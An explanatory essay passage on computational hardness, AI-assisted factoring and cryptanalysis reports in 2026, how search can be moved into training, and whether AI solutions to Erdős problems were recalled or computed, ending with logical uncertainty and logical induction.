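Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260 on 3 September 2026 (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher then broke the record again with the help of Claude and idle graphics chips. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks such records, attributes the advances to faster engineering of the same sieve. Google DeepMind's agents have also found cheaper ways to attack the 1,024-bit keys that some old systems still use, but 2,048-bit keys remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

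### Which problems are known to be hard

The sieve is a much better way to factor than trial division, but nobody has proved that it is the best way. There is also no proof that the pseudorandom bits are hard to predict or that the eavesdropper can't quickly work out the secret. Claims that an observer with limited time can't learn something usually rest on a problem that experts believe is hard but haven't proved to be.

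Some problems have been proved to need a minimum amount of computation. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in chess, generalised to n-by-n boards, takes exponential time. More proofs followed in the autumn of 2026. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) describes how OpenAI first found a way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, and then proved that exponent optimal for programs that use only arithmetic operations. OpenAI and Anthropic also each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an arithmetic counterpart of P versus NP. Its best-known consequence is that no arithmetic program of polynomial size can compute the permanent, a formula like the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus.

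P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. It asks whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time (the class NP) can also be solved in polynomial time (the class P). Aaronson recounts a 1956 letter in which Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann essentially the same question about proofs. Checking every string of 1,000 symbols to see whether it is a proof would take longer than the stars will last. Gödel wrote that if a much faster general method existed, machines could replace mathematicians on yes-or-no questions. Nearly all experts think that no such method exists.

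If P equalled NP, pseudorandom generators could not exist, because checking a seed is easy and finding one would then be easy too. Proving that a generator exists would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP. Nobody has done so, which means the theorem about the million bits describes programs that have not been proved to exist. It is also unknown whether P ≠ NP would guarantee that generators exist. Factoring is in a similar position, because its solutions are easy to check. A proof that factoring is hard would prove that P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP would leave open whether factoring is hard.

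One assumption of this sort has already failed. In the 3-SAT problem, a computer must decide whether any choice of values meets every condition in a list, where a condition might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every choice for n variables takes 2^n attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, states that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, in proportion to n × log log n / √(log n) (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

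The new algorithm has no practical effect. Ignoring constants, the exponent falls to a fiftieth of n only when n is a number with about 300,000 digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's settings that it is plain exhaustive search for any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. The theoretical effect is larger, since researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in the *Computational Complexity* post that those problems may still be hard, but researchers have lost that reason for thinking so. The algorithm also doesn't lead to faster solutions for many other problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

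Within a day of the refutations, Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)*, adapted the technique to prove a faster guaranteed time for factoring without random choices, and checked the proof in Lean. In November, Google's AI system Cogentic improved on this by proving, with no unproved assumptions, that an algorithm can factor any number in time of the same general form as the number field sieve, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*. The previous best proof of that kind dated from 1992. The sieve already ran at roughly that speed in practice, so the proof replaced an assumption about this kind of running time but did not make actual factoring faster. Rumours that a company had a practical polynomial-time method also circulated that month, but Aaronson rejected them, according to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical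 RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026).

A more serious warning came on 2 December, when three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies published no details. The next day, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

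Outsiders have had to infer the rest. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes from the agencies' recommendations that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much internet traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, and that RSA might be safe for now. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare first told people to assume that RSA was affected too, according to *Prince* (Constantin, 2026). He then backed off and advised them to follow the official guidance, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026). Outsiders can't check which of these readings is right until someone publishes the method.

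| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Perfect play in n-by-n chess takes exponential time | Proved in 1981 |
| Multiplying n-by-n tables takes about n^2.25 arithmetic steps | Proved in November 2026 |
| P ≠ NP | Open, widely believed |
| Pseudorandom generators exist | Open, would imply P ≠ NP |
| Factoring takes more than polynomial time on ordinary computers | Open, would imply P ≠ NP |
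| 3-SAT takes exponential time | Refuted in October 2026 |
| 256-bit elliptic curves are secure | In doubt, details unpublished |

### Search during training and search during play

When a problem can be solved by computation, a system can do the work in advance and keep the results. Chess endgames are the extreme case. Programmers have worked backwards from checkmate to find the value of all roughly 420 trillion positions with seven or fewer pieces, and stored the values in about 18 terabytes of tables. A program with these tables plays such endings perfectly without any search.

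No disk could hold such a table for the whole game, so AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero compress the results of search into a network. Silver and colleagues described the method in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses these outputs to explore 1,600 continuations and produces better probabilities. The program plays against itself using the improved probabilities, and training adjusts the weights to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the search's and its estimate of the winner closer to the game's result. The improved network then makes the next search better.

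After 40 days of training and 29 million games, Silver and colleagues compared the network with and without search. They measured playing strength in Elo ratings, on which a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score ten times as much as the opponent.

| Go program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search, 5 seconds a move | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
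| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, one pass a move | 3,055 |

With a single pass per move, the network nearly matched an earlier program that had beaten a professional by searching on 176 graphics chips, so its weights held much of what that program had needed search to find. But training had not made search unnecessary. The full program was rated 2,130 points higher than the network alone, which means the network alone could expect to win about one game in 200,000 against it.

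Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measured how much extra training can replace search in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Ten times as much computation in training let a program reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search per move, down to a minimum of one position. A program that needed to examine 225 positions per move could therefore play as well by examining one if it had a hundred times the training. The extra training reduces total computation only if the program plays enough moves. If training takes a million units of computation and each move takes 15, then using nine million more units in training saves 14 units per move, which makes up for the extra training after about 640,000 moves. Jones tested only small boards, and the rate could differ a lot in other games.

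In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind did all the search for a chess program in advance, while producing its training data. They had the chess engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in positions from ten million human games, then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the evaluations. The 15 billion evaluations would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The network reached a rating of 2,895 on the website Lichess, in the range of strong grandmasters there, without exploring any continuations when choosing its moves. It was still roughly 400 points weaker than the Stockfish that had produced its examples.

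### What training can move into the weights

Language models can absorb computation in the same way. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained a small model to multiply by writing out every step, then removed the steps a few at a time while continuing to train it on the right answers. By the end it could multiply two nine-digit numbers without writing out any steps, with up to 99% accuracy. Training on questions and answers alone had failed beyond four digits. There are about 8 × 10^17 pairs of nine-digit numbers, far more than the model's 124 million weights could store, so it must have learned to do the calculation inside a forward pass.

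Not every chain of thought can be compressed into a single forward pass this way. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta tried something similar, training a model on final answers that it had reached by slower methods. This worked for several tasks, such as judging the quality of text, but barely helped with arithmetic word problems. Multiplication suits a forward pass because much of it can happen in parallel, but a word problem may need one result before the next step can begin, which is hard to fit into one pass.

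Text that models write for training other models, called synthetic data, works on the same principle. Finzi and colleagues note that developers rely on it as they run out of human text, even though the data processing inequality seems to make it worthless. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a model released in 2024, partly on about 400 billion tokens of it. The value of synthetic data depends on whether any computation went into the text beyond writing it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the unchecked output of the one before. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

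AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, used a great deal of computation to create its training examples. The researchers generated about a billion random diagrams, had a program deduce everything it could from each, and kept the conclusions with their proofs. This produced 100 million distinct examples without using any human proofs. A language model trained on these examples, working with the deduction program, solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. Deducing what follows from chosen premises is easier than searching for a proof of a given theorem, and the examples teach the model where to look in that search.

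The same trick produces unlimited examples for factoring. A developer could multiply pairs of 100-digit primes and train a model to recover the primes from the products. Every example would be correct, and each product would determine its factors. But a pass through a very large model takes perhaps 10^12 operations, so to factor a new 200-digit number in one pass, the model would have to learn a method billions of times faster than the sieve. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible, and if one exists, more examples might help to find it. If none exists, no number of examples can teach a model to factor such numbers in one pass.

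The factors of RSA-200 are now on Wikipedia, where a model can learn them like any other fact. But factoring a new 200-digit product of two secret primes with the number field sieve would take about as many steps as factoring RSA-200 did.

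## What the record in mathematics shows

Mathematics is the clearest place to ask whether a model recalled an answer or computed it, because a proof needs no new observation. The question is still hard to settle because a finished proof looks the same either way, as mathematicians learned from a website of old problems.

### Problems that only looked open

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind more than a thousand questions, from minor curiosities to central problems in number theory. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them for his own use and put the list online, according to Quanta Magazine. The site marks each problem as solved or open. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025), "open" roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet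 for a published solution and didn't find one.

Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, spent an idle evening in October 2025 browsing the list. That month, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems listed as open.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia for a week in December on all 700 problems that the site still listed as open. Aletheia checks its own answers, and 212 passed that check. Mathematicians graded these by hand and could not decide on 12. Of the other 200, 137 were wrong and 63 were correct. But 50 of the correct ones answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, for example because the problem had lost a condition in copying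 or used a term with two accepted meanings. The remaining 13 answered the question he intended.

| What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|
| Solved the problem, with no earlier solution found | 2 |
| Solved one part of the problem, with no earlier solution found | 3 |
| Worked out a solution, which people then found in the literature | 3 |
| Pointed to a published solution | 5 |

Feng and colleagues at first counted nine new solutions. Further searches and outside experts reduced the count to five, but none of the four was removed because of a mathematical mistake. The team thinks none of the remaining five would make a research paper alone, and that some are at the level of exercises for graduate students who know the existing results.

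Some social media users credited OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with solving problem 333, although Aletheia had already found a published solution.

### A contest question and a new theorem

Problem 397 is about the number of ways to choose n things from 2n, written here as B(n). For example, B(2) = 6 and B(3) = 20. The problem asks whether only finitely many pairs of products of these numbers are equal, if no value of n appears twice. The answer is no. For any whole number a from 2 upwards, let c = 8a² + 8a + 1. Then

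B(a) × B(2a + 2) × B(c) = B(a + 1) × B(2a) × B(c + 1)

With a = 2, this gives B(2) × B(6) × B(49) = B(3) × B(4) × B(50). Checking the general formula takes a few lines, because B(n + 1) is B(n) multiplied by 2(2n + 1)/(n + 1), so almost everything cancels. The hard part is guessing the form of the equation. Once someone has done that, finding c is easy too.

Aletheia found a simple counterexample. GPT-5.2 Pro, working with Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, later found the same one. The problem then turned out to be a variant of a question from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

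Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning log and concluded that the model had not copied the published solution. But it might have absorbed the solution, or a discussion of it, during pretraining, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". The argument is so short that it's hard to tell whether the model remembered the trick, learned it from similar contest questions or worked it out.

Problem 728 held up better. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto, a mathematician at Cambridge, used GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to produce a proof in Lean. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, translated it into ordinary mathematics and describes it as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by an AI system on its own. The problem is about factorials, and the proof turns it into a question about when one binomial coefficient divides another:

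C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m)

C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. The proof shows that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m) for infinitely many m, even when k grows in proportion to the logarithm of m. For example, when m = 3 and k = 2, C(5, 2) = 10 divides C(6, 3) = 20.

1. By a theorem that Ernst Kummer proved in the nineteenth century, a prime p divides C(2m, m) as many times as there are carries when one adds m to itself in base p. In binary, 3 + 3 is 11 + 11 = 110, with two carries, and 20 is divisible by 2 exactly twice.
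2. A carry always happens where the digit of m is at least half of p. Most large numbers have many such digits.
3. The only danger is that one of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of p, which is rare.
4. Counting the bad cases for every small prime leaves some m between M and 2M that avoids them all, for every large enough M. Larger primes cause no trouble.

Carl Pomerance had already used carries in this way to show that, for any fixed k, m + k divides C(2m, m) for almost all m. The new proof lets k grow and uses a more complicated divisor. Pomerance later extended his method to get similar results. So the new proof used a published method to reach a theorem that, as far as anyone has found, had not been published.

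The mathematician Terence Tao describes contamination as a matter of degree. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) summarises his idea as a range in which the model reproduces a solution from its training data at one end, and towards the other recombines known techniques in ways that can count as real research. Problem 728 seems to be somewhere in the middle. The proof required new computation, but not much, since a specialist who knew Pomerance's paper would have had a good idea where to start.

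### Looking for an earlier solution

Mathematicians usually check the literature by starting with the papers cited on a problem's page, moving on to later papers that cite those, and then searching for the same statement in other notation. People on the site's forum did this for problem 728, and Tao found some papers that the first search had missed. Feng and colleagues also consulted outside specialists. They report that checking the literature was the longest and hardest part of their project, harder than checking the proofs.

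Searches can miss existing solutions, and more effort only partly helps. Problem 1089 follows from a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently didn't know they had answered Erdős's question. Marshall Hall published an example in 1947 that settles problem 707, but Erdős posed the problem decades later, so searching for its name would not have led to Hall's paper. A solution can also be a special case of a more general theorem, or something that several people noticed but never thought worth publishing. Feng and colleagues think this last explanation is quite plausible for all the AI solutions that still look new.

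A literature search is also limited to what people can find, which is not the same as what a model trained on. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that after OpenAI released results on ten open problems in August 2026, some researchers in those fields raised the possibility that key ideas came from their unpublished work. A literature search could not confirm or rule out that possibility.

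An earlier solution shows only that the model could have retrieved the answer. Finding none makes retrieval less likely, especially if people searched hard and the problem had received a lot of attention. For an obscure problem, the absence of an earlier solution makes retrieval only slightly less likely.

Tao started a community wiki to track these cases. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts its entries, which run to 30 June 2026. The page is no longer updated.

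| Wiki category | Problems | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | Little human help, no comparable literature found |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | Little human help, comparable literature found afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | Little human help, comparable literature known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | Significant human help |
| Literature search | 77 | AI looked for earlier work |
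| Formalization | 184 | AI translated a proof or result into a formal language |
| Rewriting | 9 | AI helped with the writing |
| Computation | 3 | AI helped with calculations |

A problem can appear in several rows, and some entries are partial or wrong solutions. The wiki also doesn't record how many problems people tried without success, so the counts can't give a success rate. They do give some evidence of how often literature checks miss earlier work. The first two rows hold about 81 problems on which a model worked with little help and nobody knew of comparable work at the time. Someone later found such work for 24 of them, about three in ten, and people may still find earlier solutions to some of the other 57.

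Checking each case is also getting harder. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined nearly 33,000 mathematics papers from March to August 2026. Papers whose authors disclosed substantial AI help described 510 named open problems as fully resolved. The labels come from those authors' own descriptions, and nobody has traced the history of all 510 problems.

### Famous problems and long searches

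A solution to a famous problem is much less likely to have been overlooked. Bloom had criticised using his list to measure AI progress because so many of its problems were obscure, but he and Adamczewski make an exception for a few, including the unit-distance conjecture, which many mathematicians had worked on for almost 80 years.

Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Equally spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs. A suitably scaled square grid gives more, but the ratio of pairs to n grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this with arrangements where the number of pairs grows like n to a fixed power above 1. The construction uses number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions, and a method that Evgeny Golod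 and Igor Shafarevich published in 1964. Nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument.

The ingredients of the method had been in print for decades, but in a different branch of mathematics from the question, much like the papers on fish oil and Raynaud's disease. Liu reports that many mathematicians consider the method novel enough for a top journal.

Days later, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. If two companies' models could find disproofs in the same month, the combination had probably come within reach of the strongest models of the time. But the second discovery is only good evidence of this if the second team hadn't heard about the first. Knowing that a conjecture is false helps later searchers even if they haven't seen the disproof, because they can stop trying to prove the conjecture.

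Adamczewski and Bloom collected better evidence on how long such searches take. Bloom chose 68 open problems that he considered difficult and interesting, and they gave these to five models. The models worked alone, without internet access but with a library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to 72 hours and $300 of computation, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra settled two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two of Anthropic's Claude Fable models settled none.

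With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra settled five problems in total. One was the first problem on the list, which Erdős posed in 1931. It asks how small the largest member of a set of n whole numbers can be if every subset has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 works, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best previous construction had reached a fraction of about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small, using a sequence of matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero.

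| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Time for each success | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on sets with distinct sums | 2 of 4 | 27 and 84 hours | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74, on colouring infinite graphs | 6 of 6 | 5 to 19 hours | $47 to $271 |
| 126, on prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | 8 to 17 hours | $154 to $249 |
| 548, on trees inside graphs | 1 of 3 | 20 hours | $363 |
| 571, on graphs that avoid a given pattern | 1 of 3 | 41 hours | $617 |

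A stored proof should come out quickly and in much the same form every time. Astra's successes took hours, although that includes writing the proofs in Lean and so overstates the time spent finding the arguments. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three different arguments, as did the four proofs of problem 126. The long times and varied arguments look like search. The two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same, which could mean that the model strongly favours that route or that few others exist. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems produced nothing.

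The largest search with published figures is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September OpenAI proved that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in a finite time. According to Jiang and colleagues, OpenAI reported that about 10,000 agents worked at once for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing 130 billion tokens (13 million per agent), and that putting the proof into Lean took another 17 hours. The manuscript has 166 pages, so at about 1,000 tokens per page, the agents wrote nearly 800,000 tokens for each token in the manuscript.

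OpenAI released the manuscript and the Lean proof but not the model, so outsiders can check the theorem much more easily than they can retrace the search. This makes it hard to say how much was new. At about the same time, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced related work with Levent Alpöge on fluids without viscosity, and there was a dispute over credit.

In October OpenAI published results from a procedure that used much less computation. It had posed about 4,000 problems to an internal model and released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families. Most results took an average of three hours of computation each. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Dividing the number of families by the number of problems does not give a success rate, because OpenAI selected and combined the outputs, and one family can hold several related theorems.

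Less is public about the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Liu describes the release as a Lean proof with a short explanatory note rather than an ordinary paper. Such a release can convince people that the theorem is true without showing what the model tried first.

The length of a proof doesn't show how long the search was. In July Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, from 1939, says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a nonzero constant. The counterexample is a map of degree 7 in three variables. A student could check it by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place, but mathematicians had missed it for 87 years.

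### Whether an earlier model already had the answer

If one model finds a proof after days of search and a later model finds it in minutes, the later model's speed is poor evidence that the proof was latent in the first. The later model may have been trained on the first model's proof, or on useful lemmas that mathematicians published in the meantime. Its developers may also have done part of the search during training, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero, whose first network played at random even though it had the same rules as the final one.

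How long a model needs also depends on how much help it gets. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, tested GPT-5 Pro on a question about gradient descent, a method that minimises a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The question was how large the steps can be if each one is to improve the result by no more than the step before. The first version of a recent paper had proved that steps up to 1/L guarantee this, where L measures how quickly the slope of the function can change, and that steps above 1.75/L do not. The second version proved that steps up to 1.75/L also guarantee it.

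Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version of the paper. In under 18 minutes it proved that steps up to 1.5/L are safe, using a different argument from the one in the second version. OpenAI's internal models, which could think for a few hours, proved this for steps up to 1.75/L without seeing the paper. This was only one question, but it was a good test because the paper was too new to be in GPT-5's training data and the model did not search the web.

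A colleague, Alexandru Lupsasca, asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation about waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes it answered, wrongly, that there were only trivial ones. He then gave it the simpler equation for empty space, which it solved in about ten minutes. When he repeated the original question, it found the right symmetries in 18 minutes. The warm-up helped the model much as hearing Beatrice Ogden's name helped Jack, but it gave the model a better starting point for calculating rather than bringing out a finished answer.

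The way developers organise the computation can also matter. Liu compares models working alone with open-source systems that run several copies of a model and have some copies check the work of others. In one case GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof, while a system built on GPT-5.5 found a correct one in 44 minutes. In another, GPT-6 Astra could not find a new proof of a known theorem in geometry even with an expert's guidance, but a system built on Astra found one in 20 hours without that guidance. Liu helped build these systems and selected the examples, so it's unclear how often this happens, but the examples show that a single failed conversation is weak evidence about what a model's weights make possible.

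A model that gives every token some chance would eventually write out any proof if it ran for long enough, and so would someone choosing tokens by rolling dice. Saying that a proof was latent in a model is therefore informative only if we also say how many attempts, how much reasoning and how many hints the model would have needed.

### Testing a model from before the discovery

One could measure this directly by going back to an older model.

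1. Choose a model whose training data ends before the discovery, and whose developer did not use a related model to make it.
2. Ask for the deciding idea, or for the counterexample itself, and make the model answer at once, without a chain of thought or tools. Asking for a whole proof would defeat the purpose, because writing several pages gives the model thousands of forward passes in which to work things out.
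3. Repeat this many times and count the right answers.
4. Do the same with theorems that were certainly in the training data, to see how often this way of asking brings out something the model has stored.
5. Allow more and more reasoning, and note when right answers begin to appear.

If one answer in a thousand contains the right idea, the model is about ten bits short of it, and anyone who can check answers quickly could find it in about a thousand tries. If a million answers contain nothing useful, but the model easily produces the known theorems used for comparison, the idea was probably not stored. If the idea then appears after ten hours of reasoning, those ten hours are a reasonable measure of how much computation it required. Without the comparison, a failure would be ambiguous, because models can recall some stored facts only with a chain of thought.

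Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran a similar experiment in *OpenFrontiers*, with reasoning allowed from the start. They collected 110 problems that were open until 2026 and have since been solved, and tested seven AI agents on 40 of them under several conditions. Without access to the literature, no agent solved more than seven, and most of the successes were on three problems that people had solved with short constructions. With access to the live internet, the best agent solved 27, but nearly always after downloading the published solution.

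These agents could think at length and still mostly failed, so a model that has to answer immediately would presumably do no better. But the failures don't prove that the solutions were far from what the agents already knew. An agent had to write its proof in Lean, which can be harder than finding the argument, and Yao and colleagues found that strong agents tended to give up on hard problems well before their time ran out.

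The experiment also had a problem with the first step. For 55 of the 110 problems, the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics, and 46 of those credit OpenAI's models. A model from the same family may have learned something from that work even if its official cutoff date is earlier. Yao and colleagues therefore excluded, for each model they tested, the problems its own family had helped solve. Uncontaminated test cases will become rarer as AI systems prove more theorems.

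Peter Sarnak, a number theorist at Princeton, has proposed a test that takes away the literature instead of the reasoning. Jiang and colleagues describe his "AlphaZero Test", in which a theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, with no outside data or theory. Srinivasa Ramanujan made the conjecture in 1916 about the numbers that appear when one multiplies out

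q × (1 − q)²⁴ × (1 − q²)²⁴ × (1 − q³)²⁴ × …

The number in front of q² is −24, for example, and the number in front of q³ is 252. Ramanujan conjectured that for a prime p, the number in front of q^p is at most 2p^(11/2) in size. For p = 2 that limit is about 90. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in 1974 using geometry that other mathematicians had spent decades developing. If a prover succeeded from the bare statement, we would learn how much computation can replace those decades of theory. Sarnak has not run the test. It would not work on an ordinary language model, because the training data includes Deligne's work. Someone would have to build a prover that starts from the rules alone, as AlphaZero did.

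## What a model's guess means before the answer is worked out

A model asked whether a conjecture is true before the search for a proof has begun will usually reply with an opinion or a percentage. Suppose that in 2025 a model put the chance that the Riemann hypothesis was true at 90%. The figure expressed logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a question whose answer logic has fixed but nobody has worked out. It did not mean that the hypothesis would turn out true nine times in ten, because the axioms already fixed the answer.

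### Certain of every digit of pi

Standard probability theory does not allow that 90%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 as an example. Under the rule in Elga and Rayo's sunny-and-windy example, nobody may be more confident in a statement than in something it implies. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a mathematical truth follows from anything. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore also be certain of the digit. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning gives the claim a probability of 0, so the only probabilities allowed are 0 and 1.

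A common defence of these rules is that people who break them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out that in mathematics a bookmaker can guarantee a loss just by knowing something the customer doesn't. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that the digit is a 7, and sells the bookmaker a ticket for 10p that pays £1 if it is. If the bookmaker has looked up the digit and it is a 7, the customer is certain to lose 90p. The customer's mistake was to bet against someone who knew the digit, which doesn't make 10% an unreasonable estimate.

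In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that a person's probabilities need to respect an implication only once she has recognised it. In 1983 Daniel Garber treated "A implies B" as a further statement that a person can doubt and later learn. This helped explain how a fact scientists already knew could support a new theory. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it. Since they already knew about the oddity, it was the discovery that the theory implied it that raised confidence in the theory. Garrabrant and colleagues object that Hacking's proposal leaves open what probability a statement should have before anyone finds the implication.

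### Ten digits and a hundred digits

Before a model computes a digit of π, the natural probability for it to give each possible value is one in ten. The digit 7, for example, appears 99,800 times in the first million decimal places. Nobody has proved that π is a normal number, meaning one in which every string of digits appears as often as it would by chance, but mathematicians are extremely confident that it is, according to the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023).

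Counting earlier digits of π therefore leaves the chance of a 7 at one in ten, and nobody knows a quick test that would favour some digits over others. If a friend looks up the digit and says only that it is odd, the chance of a 7 rises to one in five. A laptop can calculate π that far in under a second, after which the chance is 0 or 1.

Quick tests help in deciding whether a random 100-digit number is prime. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln N of the whole numbers near N is prime, and the natural logarithm of 10^100 is about 230, so the number has about a 1 in 230 chance of being prime before any tests. Learning that it is odd doubles that chance, because half of all whole numbers are even and 2 is the only even prime. Ruling out divisibility by 3 multiplies the chance by 3/2, and in general ruling out divisibility by a prime p multiplies it by p/(p − 1).

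| What the guesser has worked out | Chance that the number is prime |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 230 |
| It is odd | 1 in 115 |
| It is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 | 1 in 61 |
| It is not divisible by any prime below 100 | 1 in 28 |
| It is not divisible by any prime below a million | 1 in 9 |
| It has also passed ten rounds of the Miller–Rabin test | Over 99.999% |
| A complete primality proof | Certain |

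Each round of the Miller–Rabin test does a short calculation with a randomly chosen number. A prime always passes, and a composite number (one with smaller factors) passes a given round at most a quarter of the time. Among a million numbers with no prime factor below a million, about 107,000 are prime and pass all ten rounds. Of the other 893,000, on average fewer than one passes all ten. A single failure proves that a number is composite, so the probability that it is prime can drop to 0 at any round. A computer needs only seconds to prove whether a number of this size is prime.

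*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) gives the example of a bet on a license plate number. A car passes with the number 7614829 on its plate, and a friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite. About 6% of numbers that size are prime. This one is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the probability that it is prime to 22% (24% without rounding). The bet is worth taking because it breaks even at a 9% probability that the number is prime. The number turns out to be composite (271 × 28099), so the bet loses.

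The 22% was still a good estimate, since someone who took such bets on many plates would make money. Kosoy makes this precise by drawing questions at random from a family and measuring the average squared error of the guesses. An estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time method does better by more than a negligible amount. The probability then depends on both the question and how much calculation the guesser can do.

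This is harder to apply to a single famous conjecture. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, and nobody knows whether an odd one exists. Kosoy notes that anyone can settle the bet on the number plate within a known time, but a bet that no odd perfect number exists might stay open forever. It is also unclear which other conjectures belong in the same family.

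### A market in mathematical statements

In 2016, Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed logical induction, a standard for assigning probabilities to every statement in a formal language. They describe it as a market in which each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day, a reasoner publishes a price for each share, and that price is the probability it gives the statement. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements.

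The traders are computer programs that read the prices and place orders. Each must compute its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed sum. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits the market.

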